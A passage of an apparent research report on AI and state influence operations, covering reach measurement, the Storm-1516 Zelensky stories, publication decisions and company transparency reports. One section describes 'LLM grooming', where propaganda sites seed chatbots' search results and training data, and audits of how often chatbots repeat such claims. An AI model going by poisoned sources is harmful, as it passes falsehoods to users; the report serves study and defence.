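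Loss of skill would take longer to notice. Antibot4Navalny's volunteers recognise their "species" of fake account because they have read many posts. A newcomer who sees only what the AI has selected may never learn what ordinary posts look like, and so would be unable to tell when the selection is wrong. No trial described here lasted long enough to measure this. Investigators could reduce the risk by having AI criticise their work instead of doing it. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes a study with more than 800 participants in which people who received counter-arguments from a language model were more likely to write better notes.

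Performance in smaller languages is another problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro did barely better than guessing at detecting propaganda in Arabic, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, and models have been trained on far less Latvian or Georgian. Antonakaki and Ioannidis covered only English and Russian, although much of the Telegram discussion of the conflicts they studied is in Arabic, Hebrew and Persian. Groups that work in such languages may therefore get the least help from AI, and they also have the fewest test results for judging how well it works.

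Investigators need to take more care with confidential material than many chatbot users do. A company that hosts a model can see investigators' prompts just as it can see propagandists'. An investigator who pastes a leaked contract into a hosted chatbot gives the company a copy, which a court may order it to hand over or someone may steal in a break-in. An agreement with the company can limit what it keeps, but the investigator cannot verify that the company complies.

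Running an open-weight model on the investigator's own computer avoids this, but the results are usually somewhat worse. Sahitaj and colleagues trained four small models to imitate the large one that had helped their annotators. The best reached an F1 score of only 0.29 when it had to reproduce both the exact phrases and their labels. Researchers at Tencent and several Chinese universities have released GeoVista, an open-source model that works out where images were taken. *GeoVista brings open-source AI geolocation to near-parity with top commercial models*, published by The Decoder, describes it as close to the best paid services. But it searches the web, so even a local copy can reveal what an investigator is looking for.

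Many of the best tools also come from companies that investigators may need to criticise. Google makes AI Mode and owns YouTube. AI4OSN depends on X for its posts and on OpenAI for its labels. This dependence can harm an investigation even if no company sabotages it. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed o4-mini-high from its menu of models, so investigators lost the best photo-location tool Bellingcat had found up to then and could no longer repeat earlier work with it. Groups can protect themselves by saving prompts and answers, recording the model's exact version and making sure no finding depends on one vendor's output.

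### Who gains more from the same tools?

Operators have several advantages over investigators. They can tolerate mistakes, because a clumsy post does them almost no harm, while one false accusation can ruin an investigator's reputation. They also need no permission to publish, whereas investigators depend on access to data that AI cannot supply. Olejnik and colleagues add that the important signals may become clear only after a campaign is over.

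Investigators' gains are also limited because AI speeds up only part of their work. Suppose an investigation takes 90 hours, including 30 spent labelling posts. If AI makes labelling 3.7 times faster, as in Sahitaj and colleagues' experiment, those 30 hours become about eight. The whole investigation still takes about 68 hours, so it is only 1.3 times faster. Over roughly the period when AI tools spread, Operation Overload's monthly output of fakes more than tripled.

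Producing more content does not necessarily give operators more influence, because they still need accounts that avoid removal and audiences that pay attention. Investigators don't have to read every post, since a few hundred may be enough to expose a network of thousands. AI may help investigators most where they were weakest, such as in finding a campaign that repeats the same message in English and Russian. On present evidence, operators have probably gained more in producing content, but nobody has measured which side has gained more overall.

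A controlled contest could test whether AI helps investigators more than it helps the operators of influence campaigns. One team would add a campaign to a copy of real data, and another would look for it within a fixed budget. The organisers would repeat this with AI for neither team, for each team alone and for both. If the investigators found 60% of the campaign's accounts when neither team had AI and 40% when both did, the operators would have gained more. Some rounds should contain no campaign, so the organisers could count false alarms and compare them across political groups and languages.

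The background data would have to be real. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also hid campaigns in a simulated version of their Telegram channels, and every detection method failed because the simulated messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, so the campaigns did not stand out. The searching team should also get only the data that outsiders can obtain in practice, because a contest that provided complete records from every platform would measure how well a company could investigate.

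## Measuring reach and the effects of exposure

An investigation can show who ran a network and what it posted without showing whether anyone paid attention. Investigators need a rough estimate of an operation's reach before they publish, because a report on an operation that nobody noticed may give it its first real audience. They also need an estimate afterwards to judge whether exposing the operation did any good.

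### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | What it shows | Why it says less than it seems to |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | How much the operators produced | AI makes extra posts almost free |
| Views | How often a platform displayed a post | Operators can buy views, and a view may last a second |
| Spread to new communities | That people outside the first group passed it on | Some of them may be mocking it |
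| Press pickup | That editors noticed | A debunking is also coverage |
| Change in what people discuss | That a subject took up more of the conversation | People discuss stories they don't believe |
| Change in belief | That people think differently | Other events may have changed their minds |

The last two measures need a comparison that public data rarely supply. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that an operation's effect is the difference between what people did and what they would probably have done without it. Suppose support for military aid falls from 60% to 55% during a campaign. If it would have fallen to 56% anyway, the campaign accounts for only one of the five points.

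*Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the research and concluded that such operations can measurably change beliefs and behaviour. It also found that the studies did not yet answer the questions that mattered most to policymakers.

The table omits some harms. A researcher told The Washington Post that people who fall for a fake video with a news outlet's logo may doubt the outlet's next genuine video. Operation Overload also seems partly intended to waste fact-checkers' time, which it can do even if no ordinary reader sees the fakes.

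### The Breakout Scale

Since effects are so hard to measure, investigators often settle for describing how far an operation has spread. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, published by the Brookings Institution in 2020, sorts operations into six categories, using evidence that outsiders can check as soon as a post appears:

1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
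3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

AI companies also use the scale. OpenAI gave a Category One rating to an operation that spread false claims about ChatGPT users' data, because its posts stayed on X and most got little or no visible engagement. Storm-1516, a Russian operation that invents scandals, has reached Category Five. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of the operation's stories.

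A category reflects an operation's greatest success rather than its usual performance. Elon Musk's repost of the fake USAID video would alone put the operation behind it in Category Five, even though nearly all the operation's other posts failed. The top category also combines reach with danger, since a call for violence qualifies even if hardly anyone reads it.

The scale works less well for operations that don't want a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* cites a commercial service that used fake personas to promote clients' political messages, which Anthropic reported in April 2025. Anthropic said such operations needed measures of how well personas build relationships and join communities. The paper's proposed framework covers these, as well as conversations between people and AI and the information inside AI models. Outside investigators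 would find much of this harder to observe than a viral post.

Other frameworks exist, but EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* points out that they use different terms, such as "effect", "degree" and "effectiveness". High scores on two frameworks therefore may not mean the same thing.

### Eleven invented stories about the Zelenskys

The best evidence that an operation changed what people talked about comes from Clemson University. In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) studied 11 false stories that Storm-1516 released between July 2023 and December 2024. Each claimed that Volodymyr Zelensky or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had made an extravagant purchase, such as yachts, a French vineyard, a Bugatti or Cartier jewellery, and implied that they were stealing Western aid.

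Storm-1516 spreads its stories by "narrative laundering". The operators first put a story online, often on a website that imitates a Western news outlet (placement). Paid influencers and other channels then pass it on, which hides where it came from (layering). Finally, real people repeat it without being paid (integration). VIGINUM examined 77 of the operation's stories and found no widespread use of bots to promote them.

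The researchers chose a distinctive word or phrase for each story. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelensky and Bugatti together before the fake appeared, and people could hardly discuss the story without the word. To find the story's share of the conversation, the researchers only had to divide two numbers:

posts mentioning both Zelensky and Bugatti / all posts mentioning Zelensky

They got these totals from Sprinklr, a commercial monitoring tool. About 75,000 posts a day on X mentioned the couple by name, or more than 40 million over the 18 months. Collecting the text of every post would have been very expensive at X's current API prices. In Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Warren explains that many monitoring tools count posts containing certain words even if they don't supply the posts. The team needed full text only for a random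 sample of 40,000, which a language model sorted into posts that accused Zelensky of corruption, posts that debunked such accusations, and the rest.

For each story, the researchers compared the four weeks before its release with the week of release and the four weeks after. That gave 99 observations. Their model was, in effect:

share in a given week = the story's usual level + the change typical of that week + error

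The table gives the average changes in percentage points. An asterisk marks those that could easily be chance.

| | Posts on X with the story's words | Posts on X alleging corruption | Google searches with the story's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual level | Under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Week of release | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| One week later | +0.9 | −0.6* | +2.5 |
| Two weeks later | +1.6* | −0.6* | +0.8 |
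| Three weeks later | +0.3* | +2.0* | +0.4* |
| Four weeks later | +0.3* | +0.7* | +0.3* |

A story accounted for about 8% of the conversation about Zelensky on X in its first week, or about 40,000 posts in an average week. The rise in corruption claims was nearly as large, which suggests that the new stories mostly added to existing accusations rather than replacing them.

The first column is strong evidence that Storm-1516 caused the change, because it is hard to think of another reason for thousands of people to connect Zelensky with a Bugatti. The second is weaker evidence, because some of the extra accusations would have appeared anyway if the operators released stories when people were already arguing about aid to Ukraine. The language model also made mistakes when tested on a sample that people had labelled. It was right about 87% of the posts it marked as alleging corruption, but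 it found only 58% of the posts that did allege it.

The 8% is an average of shares of the discussion, so it depends on how much else people were posting. A story that prompted 8,000 posts in a week would make up 7.6% of the discussion if every day that week were as quiet as X's quietest day in the study, but only about 0.3% if there were 400,000 posts a day, as there were during one of Zelensky's visits to Washington.

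The study's boldest claim extrapolates from these results. Storm-1516 released about one story a week, and Warren and colleagues estimate that if its other stories did equally well, the operation influenced roughly 7% to 10% of the discussion of its chosen topics throughout the 18 months. But those stories covered different topics, and only 21 of the 65 known ones targeted the Zelenskys. If all 21 had followed the pattern in the first column, they would have averaged about 3% of the conversation about Zelensky over the whole period. The 11 stories in the study may also have been unusually successful, since a story about a president's Bugatti is easy to remember.

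### Talk without belief

The study did not measure whether anyone believed the stories. A post containing "Zelensky" and "Bugatti" might repeat the claim, question it or joke about it. People who searched for the story on Google may have been checking whether it was true.

Warren and colleagues argue that influence operations can have effects other than changing people's beliefs. Earlier studies compared people who saw posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency with similar people who did not, and found no change in political attitudes or voting. Such studies would miss effects on people who heard a story from a friend but never saw the original post. Politicians may also respond to what their supporters seem to be saying, even if few voters have changed their minds.

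This is plausible, and the paper mentions that Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, linked to the yacht story while attacking aid to Ukraine. But Greene already opposed that aid. The paper also notes that support for Ukraine fell among Republican-leaning Americans but not among Democrats. Many other things could explain this, including what Republican leaders were saying. To show an effect on policy, researchers would need evidence that the stories led politicians to misjudge public opinion and then act differently.

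Fact-checkers checked nearly every story, often quickly, but posts alleging corruption still outnumbered posts debunking such claims by more than 27 to one. This ratio makes fact-checking look somewhat worse than it was because it includes every accusation of corruption against Zelensky, not just the 11 invented ones. The language model also processed only the text of each post, so it could have missed corrections in images or linked articles.

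### "Cheap Tricks" and the evidence of low reach

In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine AI-enabled operations and found that AI had made them faster and larger but not much better. The content had bad grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and near-identical headlines on supposedly unrelated websites. Publicly visible engagement was usually minimal.

High view counts could hide a lack of genuine engagement. Shadow Play, a set of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, had 730,000 subscribers and 120 million views across more than 4,500 videos, or roughly 27,000 views per video. Yet some videos had no comments, and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. Another group of channels used cloned celebrity voices to praise India, and their view counts rose without a matching rise in likes or comments.

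Much of the disagreement with the Clemson study comes from how the operations spread their material. Most of those in *Cheap Tricks* relied on their own fake accounts and websites, which few people followed, while Storm-1516 paid influencers who already had an audience. The two studies also counted different things. Engagement with an operation's own posts can be close to zero even if a story later spreads widely in other people's words. One of Graphika's cases, a Russian operation called CopyCop that runs fake news sites, may be an example. Its posts got minimal engagement, but VIGINUM judged that the operation had achieved very high visibility.

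Graphika's sample may also favour clumsy campaigns, which are easier to catch. Its report is from November 2025, and by August 2026 Meta had found operations of varying skill using AI video.

Some evidence suggests that AI can increase propagandists' output without making it less persuasive. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* describes a study of nearly 23,000 articles from DCWeekly, a Russian-backed fake news site. After the site's operators adopted AI, they doubled their output, and the articles remained as persuasive as before. But persuasive articles only help a propagandist who can get people to read them, so this result is consistent with Graphika's finding that reach is the harder problem.

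### Did Russian propaganda "infect" chatbots?

An operation might also reach people through AI chatbots. The Pravda network, which recycles pro-Russian material on many websites, has few obvious human readers. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argued in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that its real audience was AI systems. They reported for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false stories 33% of the time. Researchers call deliberately seeding such material "LLM grooming".

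Grooming could work in two ways. A developer might train a model on the articles, or a chatbot might find them when it searches the web for an answer. The second is quicker, and it is easier to observe because many chatbots list their sources.

A team at the universities of Manchester and Bern tested the claim in April 2025 and got a very different result. *LLMs grooming or data voids* reports that only 5% of answers from four chatbots supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. An ISD audit in autumn 2025 found that nearly one in five chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine cited Russian state-controlled outlets, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers.

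| Audit | What it asked | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories, each asked in three styles | Answers repeating the story | 33% |
| Manchester and Bern, April 2025 | 13 questions, most about very specific claims | Answers confirming the claim | 5% |
| ISD, autumn 2025 | 300 questions about the war, in five languages | Answers citing Russian state-linked sources | 18% |
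| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Questions on claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Answers repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |

These rates measure different things. The 70% includes answers that named Russia's defence ministry as the source and warned that the claim was unconfirmed. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral Large presented it as true in 48% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%. That is still a lot, about 34% and 20% of all answers.

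The gap between the first two audits also narrows when the comparison is limited to answers that linked directly to Pravda sites. Riddle reports that 56 of NewsGuard's 450 answers did so, or 12%, compared with 8% in the Manchester and Bern study. The larger disagreement is over what counts as repeating a claim. The Manchester and Bern researchers say NewsGuard mixed answers that endorsed a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. But NewsGuard had a separate category for debunking, which covered 48% of answers according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database, so the dispute is probably about answers that fell between endorsing and debunking a claim.

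Results also depend on the chatbot and the style of question. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims in the Manchester and Bern study. Odessa Journal reports that the share of answers citing Russian sources in ISD's audit rose to about 25% when the questions were openly manipulative.

The Manchester and Bern team think "data voids" explain most of the problem better than grooming does. A data void is a subject that reliable sources barely cover, so a search finds mainly unreliable ones. All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites were answers to very specific questions, and none were answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims. But the two explanations are compatible. An operator can create a void by inventing an event, since no reputable newspaper will have covered it.

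Russian state-aligned sites reported that Russian forces had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. In the 2026 audit, the auditors asked Mistral about this eight times. Some of the answers were that there was no evidence, while others presented the capture as fact. Because answers can vary this much, a single test of a chatbot is not much use.

Blocking known propaganda sites may not keep false claims out of AI answers. Excluding a list of 191 sites cut their appearances in Claude's search results from 30 of 34 matched answers to one, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change. Claude could presumably find the same claims elsewhere, so an audit that counts only citations may miss propaganda that arrives through another site.

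Mainstream chatbots were still citing Russian propaganda in July 2026, according to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). *Language models trained on state media sources launder propaganda*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes research in *Nature*, focused mainly on China, which found that state control of the media can also affect models through training. But none of the four audits used a representative sample of the questions people ask. If one question in 100,000 concerns a village like Volnoye, even a 70% failure rate would affect very few users. AI companies could settle how many people are affected by releasing aggregate figures on how people use their chatbots.

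### Deciding whether to publish

Publicity can help an operation. The people behind Operation Overload's emails wanted it, and operators may also want press coverage to show their sponsors. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, describes Russian operatives who used ChatGPT to write reports for their bosses. A headline about a "massive Kremlin campaign" would be useful in such a report. The Manchester and Bern researchers say Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

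Exaggerated coverage may also lead people to dismiss real opponents as foreign agents, as some did during the Yandex episode.

The usual reply is that silence also does harm. A candidate who doesn't know about a false accusation cannot answer it, and a platform has less reason to act if nobody is watching. Operators can also tell their bosses that a campaign succeeded whether or not a newspaper mentions it. Storm-1516's stories spread mainly through influencers with large followings, so ignoring the stories would not have stopped them from spreading.

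Each argument is right in some cases, and the Breakout Scale helps identify which. The hijacked Bluesky accounts' posts averaged 50 views, so a national newspaper that repeated one of their claims would have given it far more exposure than the operators did. For an operation in Category One or Two, it often makes sense to warn the platform and the people targeted, then describe the method later without repeating each claim. Once a story has reached the press or a prominent politician, a prompt public correction carries little risk of spreading it much further.

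Even a post with 50 views may still need an immediate warning if it tells voters to go to the wrong polling station or encourages an attack. An investigator might delay a report on a widely seen operation if publication would identify a source, or if the evidence is still too weak to support the main claim.

Investigators should archive the evidence before they contact anyone, because a platform may remove the accounts and a company may edit its website, as GoLaxy did after The New York Times contacted it. A good archive includes the full page, its address, the time of capture and a cryptographic hash, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Saving a copy with an independent service also helps. Graphika's report could still show CopyCop's fake news sites because public web archives had kept them.

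The people at most risk should usually hear next. They include confidential sources, anyone the operators have impersonated or falsely accused, and the owners of hijacked accounts. The platform needs a full list of accounts and enough time to check it. Anyone accused in the report of running the operation should get a chance to respond, but not so early that they can destroy evidence or threaten a source.

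Investigators also have to decide what to name. Threat indicators, such as web addresses, are usually worth publishing, and Meta puts brackets around the dot in each address so that readers can't click on it by accident. A report should name a company only with a clear level of confidence. Investigators rarely have a good reason to name ordinary users who shared a false story, and a freelancer who made a logo may not have known who the client was.

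### After publication

Platforms often remove some of the exposed accounts, but removal rates vary widely. YouTube had left most of DFRLab's war-news channels active by the time of publication, while X had removed most of the posts in ISD's later 2025 sample. Neither result measures the effect of publication, because X might have found the same posts anyway, and the YouTube channels were counted before the platform had time to respond.

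Many operations continue after they are exposed. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found Shadow Play still producing videos two years after the Australian Strategic Policy Institute exposed it. After OpenAI exposed a Chinese-origin operation called Sneer Review in June 2025, Graphika saw accounts on X using the same tactics for several campaigns. Some of the campaigns supported China and others opposed it, which suggests a contractor with more than one client.

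Storm-1516 may have grown after it was exposed. The BBC and Clemson brought it to wide public attention in late 2023, but the Bugatti story still spread in July 2024. Maitland and Lee (2025) found in *400 and Counting* that Storm-1516 had become more prolific by the end of 2025, and that Russian influence operations had overtaken official state media as the largest source of false claims about the war in NewsGuard's database. The database contains only claims that NewsGuard chose to debunk, so closer attention to Storm-1516 could explain part of the increase.

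Exposure may have more effect on a sponsor that has to answer to its own public. In 2022, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described a network of covert pro-American accounts, some of which promoted websites that the US military sponsored. Platforms removed the accounts and the Pentagon reportedly reviewed its practices, according to Lawfare. But in April 2026, a journalist described newer outlets in Arabic and Farsi that carried a vague US government label. The sponsor seems to have become slightly more open about its role but continued the work.

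These examples probably make exposure look less effective than it is, because researchers write follow-up reports about operations that return but have little to report when an operation quietly shuts down after bad press.

### Doppelganger after four years of exposure

Doppelganger has had more publicity than any other influence operation. Meta first reported on it in 2022. Western sanctions followed, as did a 2024 US Department of Justice affidavit with examples of its fake Washington Post and Fox News pages.

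The operators changed their methods but did not stop. In 2023 and 2024 they used chains of redirects to hide where their ads led, and showed the real destination only to people in the target country. By late 2024 most of their ads on Meta's platforms had no links, just a few words over a picture. Meta calls these "memes to nowhere" and says it typically blocks them before anyone sees them. Detection probably contributed to this change, since an ad without a link gives a platform less to trace. But without links, the ads also can't send readers to the operators' fake articles.

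In late January 2026 the campaign suddenly disappeared from Meta's platforms for more than a month. Meta does not explain the pause. The campaign returned in March with ads for Hungarians, who were about to vote, and in late May went back to targeting France and Germany. Anyone judging the effect of sanctions in February might have declared success too early.

By then the same actors were also running smaller campaigns. One, linked to the Social Design Agency, used 21 accounts and pages to promote invented news brands in the EU and Ukraine. About 1,300 accounts followed its pages. ANO Dialog, which was behind the Dmitriev campaign, ran another before Armenia's June 2026 election. That campaign supported a Russian-Armenian billionaire's party and used AI personas to address Armenians abroad. About 9,600 accounts followed its Facebook pages and 10,400 followed its Instagram accounts.

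The network behind the Dmitriev campaign also used a fictitious research institute to run opinion surveys in Moldova. GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, had exposed the institute before Meta described the network. Meta credits GLOBSEC with the exposure but does not say whether GLOBSEC's report led to the removal.

Meta argues that constant pressure lowers the quality of Doppelganger's campaigns and reduces their reach. Its evidence supports this for the main campaign, which now builds no audience. But the smaller campaigns have consistent personas, local brands and some followers, so pressure may have led the operators to improve their work. It may also have led them to work outside Meta's platforms. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes an active system of fake media sites, Telegram channels and bot accounts on X, most of which Meta can't remove.

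### Comparing exposed operations with unexposed ones

Doppelganger's history cannot show what its operators would have done if nobody had exposed them. They might have reached far more people, or lost interest sooner. Answering the question would require comparing exposed operations with similar ones that stayed secret. None of the accounts above does this, and it is difficult because researchers don't know about operations nobody has found.

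Investigators could use operations they have found but not yet published as a comparison group. Suppose several groups had 40 small networks ready to report and chose 20 at random to report first. If 70% of the accounts in the reported networks were gone a month later, compared with 40% in the others, reporting would have raised the removal rate by 30 percentage points. Attributing the full 70% to reporting would more than double the estimated effect.

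Randomizing whole networks would be better than randomizing accounts within one network, because a platform that receives reports on half of a network's accounts may find the rest by itself. The groups would also have to exclude urgent cases, such as threats of violence or lies about how to vote. Even a month's delay in reporting could be hard to justify during an election.

Besides removals, the groups could record how soon each operator returned, how much its new accounts posted and whether its stories reached new communities. To test directly whether publicity helps the operators, they could use Clemson's method on stories with distinctive words and see whether a public report shortened the conversation or gave it a second peak.

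## Checking company transparency reports against outside findings

In August 2026 Meta reported removing 35 accounts that posed as American activists, students and graphic designers. The accounts had connected only through internet addresses in the United States and Canada, but Meta said it had found links to people in Iran. It did not say what the links were. An outside investigator might be able to confirm that the accounts existed and what they posted, but would have to take Meta's word for the links to Iran.

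In most transparency reports, outsiders can test statements about public posts and websites if the company gives enough detail to find them. They usually can't test statements about logins, payments or prompts, which are often the ones that identify the operator.

### What the companies publish

| Company | Form and frequency | What an outsider gets to check |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Long reports, recently about twice a year | Numbers of accounts and followers, ad spending, screenshots, and threat indicators on the code-sharing site GitHub |
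| Google | Short bulletins, usually quarterly | Numbers of YouTube channels removed, with their languages and subjects |
| TikTok | Regular lists of networks | Numbers of accounts and followers, with each network's origin and target |
| X | Occasional announcements | In August 2026, two totals and some screenshots |
| OpenAI | Case studies, several times a year | Screenshots and the names of some websites, channels and personas |
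| Anthropic | Threat reports at irregular intervals | Descriptions of what customers asked its models to do |

Totals alone are hard to use. If Google says it removed 40 channels but doesn't name them, an investigator who reported a network to YouTube cannot tell whether those channels were part of it.

Meta gives outsiders more to check. Its August report names two web domains that posed as news sites for readers in the EU and Ukraine, and a third that redirected people to them. Investigators can use these domains to look for registration records, archived pages and links on other platforms. Checking the posts is harder, because Meta has removed the accounts. Some of Meta's claims also concern material that never became public. For example, it says it usually blocks Doppelganger's ads before anyone sees them, but outsiders can't count the blocked ads.

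Meta also publishes reports less often than it used to. Its list of past reports shows that it published monthly for much of 2020 and 2021, then quarterly from 2022 to 2024. The August 2026 report mostly covers the first half of the year, so readers might have had to wait seven months to learn about a network removed in January. The report describes a Russian network that Meta took down before Hungary's election, but it came out after the vote.

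OpenAI published at least five reports between February and October 2026, one of them about scams. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt argues that AI companies should make such reporting routine, as social media companies have over the past decade. Brandt, who used to run the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, says regular reports would give journalists and academics leads and help other companies act. The argument is good, but Meta's record suggests that voluntary reporting can become less regular.

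### Who found the networks in Meta's report?

Outside investigators would have a good claim to providing real oversight if they found many of the operations that companies remove. The obvious way to check is to count how often company reports credit them with the discovery, but only four of the nine numbered case studies in Meta's August 2026 report say how Meta found the network.

| Source named | Networks | Followers |
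|---|---|---|
| Meta's own investigation | 3 | About 375,000 |
| OpenAI | 1 | About 400 |
| None | 5 | About 373,000 |

The follower totals are rough because one person may follow several pages and some followers may be fake. Still, the networks with no named source had almost as many followers as those Meta says it found itself, so the missing credits are not limited to minor cases.

Five of the case studies don't identify what prompted Meta to investigate. They report that Meta's investigation linked the network to certain people or a certain country, but a journalist's email could have started any of those investigations. A quick reader could easily miss this and count eight of the nine as Meta's discoveries.

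Someone outside Meta therefore supplied the lead in between one and six cases, depending on how many of the five unexplained cases began with a tip. No numbered case study credits a volunteer group, non-profit, university or journalist, so outside investigators of this kind supplied the lead in at most the five unexplained cases, and possibly in none. Both upper limits assume that none of Meta's "internal" investigations started with something an outsider had published.

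A separate section of the report, on the actors behind Doppelganger, covers three more networks. Meta removed one under its rules against banned operations that return. Meta gives no source for the second, which targeted Armenia. For the third, which was behind the Dmitriev campaign, it credits the think tank GLOBSEC with first exposing the fake research institute in Moldova.

GLOBSEC's credit covers only part of the network Meta removed. The network had 69 Facebook accounts and 58 pages, and it also targeted the United States, Ukraine and several African countries. It asked emotionally charged, leading questions, then ran ads presenting the answers as trustworthy statistics. GLOBSEC could expose the institute from outside Meta, but it needed the company's data, or a great deal of luck, to connect the institute with the pages aimed at Africa.

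### Why missing credit proves little

Meta says it found the fake International Burke Institute network after reviewing information from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) does not mention passing anything to Meta, so someone who read only that report would not know about the tip.

Companies may also have good reasons to leave out a source. Anonymous volunteers may not want to be named in a report that the operators will read, and a government agency may share a lead on condition that the company doesn't name it. Sometimes a company and an outside group find the same accounts independently, and each can honestly claim the discovery. A worse reason is that a company under pressure from regulators would rather credit its own systems than a small outside group.

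Earlier reports do credit outside sources. In August 2018, Facebook said that a tip from FireEye, an American cybersecurity firm, had led it to part of an Iranian network. Google's bulletins have sometimes named the organisation that supplied a lead. In 2023, TikTok's tables showed whether the company had detected each network internally or through an external source. That is more useful than occasional credits, but "external" could mean a volunteer, a newspaper, another platform or the FBI.

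Adding up credits across several years would not solve the problem, because Meta's reports have changed in length and frequency and the company chooses which cases to describe. Fewer credits could mean that outsiders were finding less, or just that Meta was writing shorter case studies.

Transparency reports would be easier to check if they gave the day the company first noticed a network, the day it received any tip and the day it removed the accounts. Readers could then compare those dates with the date of an outside group's publication. None of Meta's nine case studies gives those dates. A short standard list of source types would also help, with separate entries for the company's own staff, another company, a government, an outside investigator and a source who asked not to be named. Every report would then have to state a type of source, without revealing anyone's identity.

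Companies seem willing to credit each other. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says its inquiry into a Cambodian scam began with a lead from WhatsApp, which Meta owns. Naming a large company is easy because it has its own lawyers and security staff and rarely needs protection from the people it helped expose.

### One fake institute, two company reports

The Burke Institute also offers an unusual chance to compare two companies' accounts of the same operation. The institute claimed to be a community of experts in Israel, and its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among them. OpenAI started with social media posts that users in Russia had generated with ChatGPT, writing their prompts in Russian and telling the model to hide any sign of their language.

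OpenAI then examined the website, which its models had not written. It sampled 36 articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One, about migration, was by three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute, but the site credited it to an Australian professor of food chemistry. Anyone can repeat this check by searching for a few sentences from each article.

Outside sources confirmed parts of the story without OpenAI's records. Brandt reports that the site listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, denied being a partner. The institute published an angry statement disputing the French newspaper Le Monde's coverage, but the statement did not address UNICEF's denial and no named person signed it.

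These checks establish that the institute lied about its experts and partners. The link to Russia depends more on company records. OpenAI and Meta both found it using different data, which is stronger evidence than one company's word. But Meta started from OpenAI's information, so the two findings are not fully independent.

Meta describes the institute as a think tank that the operators fabricated. But OpenAI found online traces suggesting that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences and in article submissions, and said it could not tell how they were connected to the operators. They might have been partners, paid staff or people whom the operators had fooled. An investigator could try to find out by asking them, or by checking conference programmes and Israeli company records.

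The two reports also give different impressions of the audience. Meta counted about 200 followers for the operation's Facebook pages and about 200 for its Instagram accounts. OpenAI found that the operators' Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 subscribers each. Some of those channels had other names, such as "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck" in German), and only sometimes posted about the institute. Both companies are probably right about what they counted, but a reader of Meta's report alone would think that almost nobody followed the operation.

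### When outsiders correct a company

AI companies can be wrong about what happens after a user copies text out of a chatbot. In October 2024, OpenAI described a Russian operation called "Stop News", which ran websites posing as news outlets for readers in Africa and Britain. OpenAI put the operation in Category Three on the Breakout Scale, largely because the fake outlets seemed to have "information partnerships" with several UK-based websites.

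In *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), OpenAI accepts that its earlier account of the operation's partnerships with British websites was probably wrong. The French agency VIGINUM and open-source researchers had shown that the partnerships were likely fictional. The operators had used technical flaws in the sites to add material without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the operation's rating to Category Two.

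This is a good example of outside checking because a company changed a published conclusion. The checking worked because the disputed evidence was on public websites, where OpenAI had no advantage. However, a government agency deserves part of the credit, and OpenAI does not name the other researchers on the page. The correction also appeared a year after the original rating, and some readers of the first report will not have seen the second.

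The same case shows how outside evidence can confirm a company's observation. OpenAI noticed that the operators were asking ChatGPT for far fewer images, but they might simply have switched to another company's image generator. VIGINUM studied what the operation published, whichever tool had made it, and also found that AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" after Meta and OpenAI published their reports. The operators therefore seem to have changed their methods. Publicity is a likely reason for the change, but the timing does not prove it.

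OpenAI couldn't identify the service behind the operation's AI newsreader, whose appearance changed during 2025. In the most elaborate cases, the operators wrote a script with ChatGPT, split it into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a video prompt for each. They apparently used these prompts in another company's model. One caption contained a French mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, so somebody had probably transcribed the caption from the soundtrack. Each AI company saw only its part of this process. The results were poor in any case, with 172 followers on the main X account and no more than four retweets on any of its posts.

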